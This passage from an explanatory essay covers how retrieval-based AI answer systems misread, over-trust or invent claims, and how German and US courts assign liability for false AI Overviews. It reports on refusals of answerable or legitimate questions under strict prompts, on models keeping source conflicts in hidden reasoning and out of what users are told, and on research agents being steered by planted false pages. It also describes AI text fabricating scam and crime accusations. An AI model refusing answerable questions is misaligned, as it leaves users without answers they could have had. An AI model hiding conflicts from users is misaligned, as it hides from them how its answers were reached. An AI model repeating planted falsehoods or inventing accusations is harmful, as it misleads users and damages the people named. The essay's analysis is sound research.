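A system can also avoid inventing a claim by declining to answer when its documents lack the information. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaithEval* on 18 models from 2024 and earlier. They removed the answers from the documents for about 2,400 questions and told the models to reply "unknown" if the answer was missing. Phi-3 Medium, a small model from Microsoft, answered 75.8 percent of questions correctly with the original documents, but replied "unknown" to only 7.4 percent of questions once the answers had been removed. Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step helped, but the best score was still only 71.8 percent.

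A model that followed this instruction perfectly would still give 1987 for the bridge, because the instruction only covers missing information and page A contains an opening year, though a false one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that prompting small models to decline to answer fails when the context is misleading.

### Quotations, dates and a second reading

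Fixes for misreading try to preserve details that models tend to omit, such as the speaker, the date or a qualifier like "perhaps". The simplest fix is direct quotation. If Copilot had quoted Alexandr Vondra by name on the benefits of NATO, his opinion would not have looked like a fact. Software can also check a quotation by searching the page for the exact words, which would have caught Perplexity's altered quotation about the Birmingham bin strike. But a system can still quote the wrong sentence, as the restaurant example shows, or one that needs its context, such as "That was in 1972" from page B.

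For outdated sources, Zhao and colleagues describe SmartBook, a system that adds keywords to a search to limit it to recent pages, such as those from the past two weeks. This limit would have kept Copilot from using a 2006 article about bird flu vaccines as current news. It would also exclude an old newspaper with the bridge's correct opening date, so it suits only questions about current events.

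Keeping the date next to a passage is less drastic, but it only helps if the model uses the date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests this with medical advice that doctors later reversed. The model sees the same evidence twice, once with a date when the advice was valid and once with a date after the reversal. It should give the old advice only with the earlier date. The paper reports that outdated evidence can make a model wrongly answer a question that it gets right without any documents.

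Hedges should also match the sources. One method in Zhao and colleagues' survey prompts the model to use words such as "possibly" where the retrieved sources are uncertain. Adding such words everywhere would misrepresent sources that make firm claims.

In a second reading, the same model or another one compares the draft with its sources. This could catch the 1972 error, because page B clearly connects that year with the council's approval. But the same kind of check flagged many sound claims in the repair study. Having a model review its own work may not be enough either. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, cites earlier work in which models were unreliable at correcting themselves without outside feedback.

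### One false page among good ones

*DRNoise* tests what happens when a false page appears among true ones. In one of its 100 tasks, an agent has to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no single record names it as the answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking article that names the wrong supplier.

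Adding the false document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7 to 15.7 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3 to 26.0 percent. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 80 percent of the tasks it had solved without the document, and Gemini on 73 percent. GPT-5.4 also averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, though it still found at least one true record every time.

The researchers then tried several changes with GPT-5.4. The last column gives the share of tasks solved without the false document on which it then gave the false answer:

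| Change | Correct, out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84% |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 | 69% |
| Instruction that distinguishes summaries from records | 64–67 | 20–21% |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 83% |
| A true report that states the answer directly | 63 | 36% |
| All the records supplied, with no searching | 91 | 8% |

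The detailed instruction worked well, but its writers knew what the trap was, so it isn't a fair test of a general defence. The tasks are also unusually hard because only the false document states an answer outright, whereas for most everyday questions some true pages also state one.

Adding the true report, a rough test of filling a data void, raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 63. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill such gaps before propagandists do. They also suggest that search engines put warning banners on searches with few good results and pass those warnings on to chatbots. Filling the gap wouldn't solve the whole problem, since GPT-5.4 still followed the false document on more than a third of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

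The forum post shows that the model discounts some weak-looking sources, but a false document can look more respectable than that. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) also found that an institution's apparent authority and the style of presentation affected whether agents adopted false conclusions, while the page's position in the search results made little difference. If that is right, moving a bad page from first place to fifth won't help much, and the system needs to leave it out.

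Position may matter more in some settings. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, created a fictional web of 15,476 articles and put one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, while that of a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust the top result too much, but they didn't test the false article in other positions.

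In this invented web, several articles supported each true claim, while a false claim usually appeared in only one, so requiring two independent sources would have caught many of the errors. GPT-5 did almost no extra checking when the false article was present, averaging 6.6 searches and page reads, compared with 6.5 without it.

Agreement among web pages can be very weak evidence that a claim is true. The Pravda network's sites all copy the same claims, so a system would have to trace where each claim came from rather than count the pages that repeat it. Requiring agreement would also remove true facts that appear on only one page, such as a small museum's opening hours.

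### Should an answer overrule its sources?

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) and Ming and colleagues scored models in opposite ways on whether a system should follow the page it has or trust its own memory when no better page is available.

In one *FaithEval* question, the model has to explain why a branch floats, using only a document that falsely says wood is magnetic. The required answer is therefore that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of these science questions correctly without documents, but gave the false document's answer only 47.5 percent of the time when it had one. Ming and colleagues count that drop as a loss of faithfulness, whereas *ClashEval* counts following a false document as the failure.

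The case for strict faithfulness is that readers can check an answer against its source, but not against the model's memory. If a system silently changed a page's 1987 to 1978, readers couldn't tell whether it had corrected a mistake or made one. A model's memory also goes out of date. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked six models about events after their training without giving them documents, and they answered only 1.3 to 10 percent correctly.

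Worse, models may be least likely to follow a document when their memory is least reliable. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that documents are least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time. A model that has learned the previous pope's name may still give it after reading a page that names the new one.

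Those who want systems to weigh their sources can reply that when page A wrongly gives the year as 1987, a reader who checks it becomes more confident in the error. Wu and colleagues argue that better searching and filtering can't remove every bad page, so a model must be able to choose between a document and its memory. They found that models followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answers, and that comparing this confidence with confidence in the document's answer improved accuracy. This helps when a model's memory is uncertain, but a model can also be confident in outdated information.

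*ClashEval* tested how well models from 2024 decided whether to trust a document or their own memory. Wu and colleagues took about 1,300 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o followed the false document 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 percent. When only the document was right, GPT-4o kept its wrong answer 4.1 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.2 percent.

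A model can reject a bad document and still give a wrong answer. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 30 mg when given the true document and 45 mg when given an altered one. When the document was altered to an absurd 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg, which was also wrong.

These results make it possible to estimate when weighing sources is worthwhile. Suppose the document and the memory disagree, exactly one is right, and the document is the right one in a share *s* of cases. Claude Opus chose correctly 90.1 percent of the time when the document was right and 58.5 percent when its memory was, so its accuracy would be

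0.901*s* + 0.585(1 − *s*)

A system that always followed the document, and read it perfectly, would have an accuracy of *s*. Claude Opus matches that accuracy when *s* is about 0.86, so using its judgement would beat always following the document only if documents were wrong in more than about 14 percent of these conflicts. For GPT-4o, which was worse at spotting false documents, the threshold is about 23 percent.

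The exact thresholds depend on *ClashEval*'s questions and altered documents, but they show why neither policy suits every system. A hospital that keeps its guidelines up to date should probably have its system follow them strictly and report anything that looks wrong. A system that searches the open web about obscure subjects will retrieve more false pages, so it has more to gain from judging whether to trust them.

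### How instructions change the balance

Lai and Huang tested newer models with both true and false passages. Their questions covered 1,827 events from before the models' training ended and 1,802 from after. For each question, they gave a model one passage at a time. The ordinary prompt let the model use both the passage and its training to give the answer it judged correct. A stricter prompt, called Verify, told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or decline.

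These are the results for the earlier events, in percent:

| Model | Followed a false passage: ordinary prompt | Followed a false passage: Verify | Correct with a true passage: ordinary prompt | Correct with a true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
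| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

Verify made every model do worse, whether the passage was true or false. In 92 percent of the cases where GPT-5.1 newly adopted a false answer, that answer replaced a correct one. Likewise, a model that knew the bridge's true opening year would replace it with a false one if a company told it to answer only from page A. When the passages were true, GPT-5.1 refused to answer nearly all the questions it no longer got right. Both failures could affect the same question. When asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021, o4-mini declined to answer with the true passage and gave the wrong name with the false one.

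The harm came from telling models to put the passage ahead of their own knowledge, which was often right, and not from having them check the passage. In a further test on 902 later events, telling models only to put the passage first made them follow false passages more often. Adding the check lowered that rate in all five models tested.

Another prompt included a warning about misleading passages and an instruction to put the model's own knowledge first. It restored 82.5 to 98.9 percent of the correct answers that Verify had displaced on the earlier events, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point.

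For later events, models had little knowledge to fall back on. GPT-5.1 followed 92.0 percent of the false passages even with the ordinary prompt. Verify cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 71.6 to 60.9 percent, but 243 of the 247 answers that stopped following the false passage became refusals. Verify also lowered the model's accuracy with true passages, from 71.6 to 56.0 percent.

Lai and Huang gave each model only one passage, so their results don't measure how well it would compare several pages. The results do show why a test needs true passages as well as false ones. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model that distrusts everything can look like one with good judgement. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that methods for making models more factual can also make them less faithful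 to their documents, which is the opposite of Verify's problem.

### Showing the reader the conflict

Instead of silently choosing one date, a system could report that page A gives 1987 but that the model's answer without the page was 1978. The reader would then have a reason to look for the old newspaper. If the model's answer turned out to be out of date, the reader would lose some time but could still find the right answer.

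Models don't reliably flag conflicts between a source and what they would otherwise answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted facts the models had repeatedly answered correctly. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was to adopt the false claim without comment, but models sometimes mentioned the conflict and adopted it anyway. Gemini and two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many products hide, than in the explanations they gave users.

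Luo and colleagues also gave the models more realistic writing tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse when the stakes were high. For an answer system, a correction is usually more useful than a refusal, as long as the reader can see that it came from the model and not from the page.

Adding that label automatically is difficult. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect claims that came from memory by comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without the documents. Their best signal had an average AUC of 0.79, but so few claims came from memory that it wasn't accurate enough to flag individual claims.

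Asking a model to report conflicts can also make it less accurate when its documents agree. When Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if their documents disagreed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on documents with no conflict fell from 90 to 85 percent, and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83 percent. Too many false alarms could lead readers to ignore the warnings.

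## Who is responsible for a false answer

None of these fixes catches every false claim, and some false claims damage the people or companies they mention. When those people or companies sue, judges have to decide whether the company that runs the answer system made the statement itself or only passed on someone else's. Their decision can depend on whether the system invented the claim, misread a source or repeated a bad one.

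### Two publishers and a scam

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. Users who accepted could get an AI Overview that began, "Yes, there are indications of scams and dubious practices". It associated the publisher with companies that had a bad reputation, listed their supposed tricks and advised readers on what to do. A second version also named one of the publisher's subsidiaries.

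The regional court LG München I (2026) found in its ruling of 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26) that none of the linked pages connected the two publishers with those companies. The first source in both overviews was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

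The court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had asked for an injunction, not damages. German law grants this kind of injunction whether or not the defendant was at fault, so the judges didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless.

At least part of the overview was a misreading. It said the publisher had billed customers after phone calls that never took place, and the judges could see that this claim came from the law firm's article about someone else. The supposed connection between the companies is harder to classify, because the system may have confused similar names or made it up, and the court didn't need to settle that either.

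### Why the court called the text Google's own

Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice. Under that decision, a search engine doesn't have to check the pages it links to, and has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation of the law. Google argued that an overview is just another way of showing what other people's pages contain.

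LG München I disagreed, mainly because the overview made new statements. It answered the question "yes", organised the material under its own headings and gave advice. Above all, it made claims that were in none of the search results. The judges held Google responsible for those claims because it had introduced the system and only Google could influence the algorithms.

The 2018 decision also rested on the practical point that a search engine can't investigate what strangers have written on their websites. The Munich judges replied that Google could at least compare its own text with the pages behind it, without contacting anyone. Google can do this before publishing an answer, and it would show whether the pages support the answer, though not whether the answer is true.

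The Munich judges also considered whether people need overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines partly because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges saw no reason to extend that protection to overviews, because links already make the internet usable.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court applied a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it, as long as the headline makes sense on its own. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. In *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, TCI Law notes that overviews now end with a small grey warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but doubts that the warning is prominent enough to change the result.

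The last argument was that the publishers might have had nobody to sue if Google were liable only for obvious violations. They couldn't sue the law firm, for example, because it had never accused them of anything.

The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained twice. It held that, after a complaint, the duty to check isn't limited to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than whose statement it was. That seems right, because a company could accept responsibility for its answers in principle and still lack the staff or software to compare a disputed answer with its sources.

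### Google's reply

After the ruling, Google said its overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google added that the overviews, like ordinary search results, can occasionally miss context or misinterpret a page, and that people can "dig deeper and verify".

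This defence doesn't address the court's main finding, that the linked pages didn't contain the overview's accusation. It would be reasonable if the overview had accurately summarised an accusation on the web. The comparison with ordinary search is also weak, because a list of links might have shown the law firm's article to the wrong person but wouldn't have added the publishers' names to it.

Connor, reporting for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle in June, wrote that Google would appeal. TCI Law says the deadline for an appeal was one month, but didn't know whether Google had met it. No higher court is known to have ruled on the case since. The injunction is provisional, and full proceedings could still end differently.

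### A faithful summary of a false accusation

Suppose a linked page really had accused the publishers of running a scam, and the overview had summarised it accurately. The Munich judges didn't decide such a case, and only some of their arguments would fit it:

| The court's argument | Invented claim | Misread source | Repeated accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overview uses Google's own words and structure | Applies | Applies | Applies |
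| No linked page makes the claim | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Google could find the error by comparing its text with the pages | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| The victim can't sue the source | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply, if the victim can find the author |

The court's treatment of customer reviews gives some idea of what it might do. Google pointed out that customers had complained online about subscriptions they had paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. Some of the overview's claims may have come from these complaints, but the court still banned the claims. They were damaging, so Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown users weren't enough. The judges also held that Google had made the claims its own by writing statements based on the reviews in words the reviews didn't contain.

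On this reasoning, Google could be liable just for rewriting a bad source, even if the gist is the same. A court might treat an exact quotation with the reviewer's name differently. But the reviews are an imperfect test, because the same overview also contained claims with no source, and the judges weren't convinced that the reviews supported everything Google had based on them. They noted, for instance, that the customers complained about bad service, not about unknowingly signing up for subscriptions.

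The court treated the disputed claims as untrue because Google hadn't shown that they were true. It did not find that every customer complaint was false. The publishers failed to stop Google from claiming that they worked with a certain debt collection agency, because the judges considered this less damaging and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false.

### Other German decisions

German courts have addressed these questions under several areas of law. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a commentary for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Vetrugno groups the Munich decision with those from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees them converging on the same result. The table also includes a Berlin decision, issued four days after Munich's, that doesn't fit this pattern.

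| Court | Date | What the AI wrote about | Area of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 September 2025 | A medical procedure | Competition | Liability possible in principle, but claim dismissed |
| Hamburg | 23 September 2025 | A claim a chatbot had fabricated | Personality rights | Personality rights apply to the fabrication |
| Hamm | 12 May 2026 | Doctors' qualifications | Unfair competition | Clinic must stop the false claims |
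| Munich | 28 May 2026 | Publishers and scams | Personality rights of companies | Google must stop most of the claims |
| Berlin | 1 June 2026 | Cheap imitations of perfumes | Trademarks and unfair competition | Claim dismissed |

In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons had challenged an AI Overview. The court accepted that an objectively incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but found that this one wasn't false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Because the surgeons' claim failed on that point, the decision gives little guidance on how much the cause of an error matters.

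The Hamm case concerned a chatbot on a cosmetic surgery clinic's website. According to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the chatbot described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither of them held. A consumer association sued, and the court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this result to a 2024 Canadian decision about another company's chatbot. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling wasn't yet final in June.

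Hamm is an easier case than Munich. A clinic knows which titles its own doctors hold, so it can check the answer without tracing where an error came from. Google doesn't know most of the companies its overviews describe that well. Even if the Federal Court of Justice upholds the Hamm ruling, that won't necessarily settle what duties a search engine has toward people and companies it has no connection to.

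In the perfume case, users asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, and Google's AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) held that a reasonably attentive user sees such a text as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content, and would do so even if the text didn't expressly refer to its sources. In the Berlin judges' view, what other people have published determines the answer, and Google doesn't control it. The Munich judges, by contrast, had given Google's control over the algorithms as a reason to hold it responsible.

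Both views of Google's control are partly right. Google chooses the model, the ranking and the checks an answer has to pass, but not what the answer says about a particular publisher or perfume.

Differences in the law and the facts may better explain the outcomes. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and Google doesn't sell perfume. The perfume company had also made clear that it wasn't complaining that Google had failed to act after a warning. *KI Flash* (2026), from another law firm, SKW Schwarz, reconciles the two decisions by how far each text moved from its sources. The perfume answers stayed close to the search results, while the Munich overview went well beyond them. If later courts adopt this view, they will have to decide whether an answer's sources support its claims.

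Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the operator's own could lead companies to suppress too much. TCI Law, which broadly agrees with the Munich ruling, sees the same risk. A company could avoid most lawsuits by stopping its system from writing anything negative about anyone, but then a user who asked whether a suspicious email was a scam would get no useful answer.

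### Repeating a libel in the United States

American law starts from the rule that a person who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first published it. A newspaper usually can't defend itself by saying that it only printed what a blog had written. If this were the only rule, it would make little difference whether an answer system had invented an accusation or copied one.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a libel in a user's post. The protection doesn't cover content that the service itself creates or develops, even in part. Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

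That makes the origin of the claim important for an answer system. In this invented example, three overviews state that a café failed its hygiene inspection when it had passed.

- **The system invented the claim.** Nobody else provided the accusation, so Section 230 is a poor defence. The company could argue that the model picked up the claim from someone's page in training, but it would have trouble showing whose.
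- **The system misread a report about the café next door.** Someone else provided the report, but the system attached the failure to the wrong café, and that mistake is what makes the sentence defamatory. The defence is still weak.
- **The system accurately repeated a blog.** The blogger provided the accusation, so the defence is at its strongest, especially if the overview quotes the blog directly. It's less certain if the system rewrote the accusation in its own words, and weaker again if "one blogger claims" became a plain statement of fact.

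The café would also have to prove fault, which the Munich publishers didn't have to do. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person usually has to show at least negligence. A company that repeated an apparently reliable page may have a good defense against a negligence claim. That defense is weaker if a simple comparison with the page would have revealed the error, or if the company kept showing the claim after a detailed complaint.

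Warnings may also count for more in other courts than they did in Munich. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it can give inaccurate information. But the only person known to have received the answer was a journalist who didn't believe it, so the ruling is a weaker guide to cases about a search feature that many potential customers may read and trust.

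### American cases against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence that customers believed a false AI answer about it. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company.

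Wolf River filed its own lawsuit in a state court in March 2025. The attorney general had sued several other solar companies, so the system may have added Wolf River to a real case, much as the Munich overview attributed other companies' conduct to the publishers. Wolf River's complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. If that's true, Google can't defend the answer as a faithful summary of those pages, although the system could have repeated the claim from a page it didn't cite.

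Google moved the case to a federal court. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reported that a judge there would hold a pretrial conference on 23 July 2025. No court is known to have decided whether Google is liable.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025 over false statements by its AI, PPC Land reports. In July 2026 a judge refused Google's request to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case can go ahead, but Starbuck still has to prove his claims.

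A man is suing Google in Illinois because an AI Overview allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders. Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025) reported that Google's motion to dismiss was still pending in November 2025.

### Whether the cause should matter to the victim

A company that loses a contract because a customer believed a false answer suffers the same loss whether the system invented the claim or repeated it from a bad page. Victims also shouldn't have to prove which happened, because the operator has whatever logs exist and can rerun the model, while the victim has a screenshot and some links. If victims had to prove it, many would lose for lack of evidence that only the operator could supply.

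The Munich procedure largely avoided this problem because nobody had to establish how the model had produced the claims. The publishers had to show what the overview contained, and Google had to show that the most damaging claims were true.

Diagnosing an error matters because different people can correct different errors. If the system invented the café's failed inspection, only the operator can fix it. If it misread the report about the café next door, the operator still has to act, though the publisher could help by making the report harder to misread. If it accurately repeated a false accusation from a blog, both the operator and the blogger usually need to act. The operator can stop the system from repeating the accusation, but the blog will keep misleading its own readers and other answer systems until the blogger corrects it.

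Correcting only the operator's copy is unreliable even for misreadings, because the system generates a new answer each time. After the Munich publishers complained, some overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. Google argued that it had revised the system and the old text no longer appeared. The court replied that the text could still return, and imposed the injunction partly for that reason.

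The two views conflict less if the law treats stopping the harm separately from paying for it. An operator that receives a specific complaint can compare the answer with its sources and withdraw any damaging claim they don't support, before anyone works out whether the model invented the claim or misread a source. If a source does support the claim, the operator should tell the complainant which page it is, so the complainant can ask its publisher for a correction. The cause can still matter when a court decides who pays damages.

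Operators shouldn't delete every supported claim that someone dislikes, though. PPC Land describes German businesses systematically using European complaint procedures to remove online reviews, and a company that does run scams would have reason to complain about an accurate overview. When someone disputes a supported claim, the operator needs evidence of whether it is true.

### Publishers named for claims they never made

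A false answer can also harm the publisher it cites. In the Munich case, the law firm had written an article warning about one company, and Google presented that article as the leading source for accusations against others. A reader who didn't open it could have concluded that the firm had made those accusations. ChatGPT similarly cited the BBC for a false claim about Merseyside Police.

The cited publisher's responsibility depends on the type of error. If an answer accurately repeats a publisher's mistake, the publisher has some responsibility for the result and can correct its page. A publisher cited for an invented or misread claim has nothing to correct, but it may still get angry calls from the person named and lose some of its readers' trust.

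The Munich court's argument about victims gives such publishers some protection, because it assumes that a source isn't liable for accusations it never made, but it doesn't give them a way to get their names removed. The law firm wasn't a party to the case, and the injunction covers what Google may claim about the two publishers but not which sources it may cite.

A correction process that accepts complaints from cited publishers, as well as from the people an answer describes, would be more useful than having publishers block the crawlers that collect their pages. A publisher can often settle a complaint quickly by showing that its page doesn't contain the claim. Blocking the crawlers would deprive the answer system of a source that had the facts right and, with Google, would also reduce the publisher's visitors from ordinary search.
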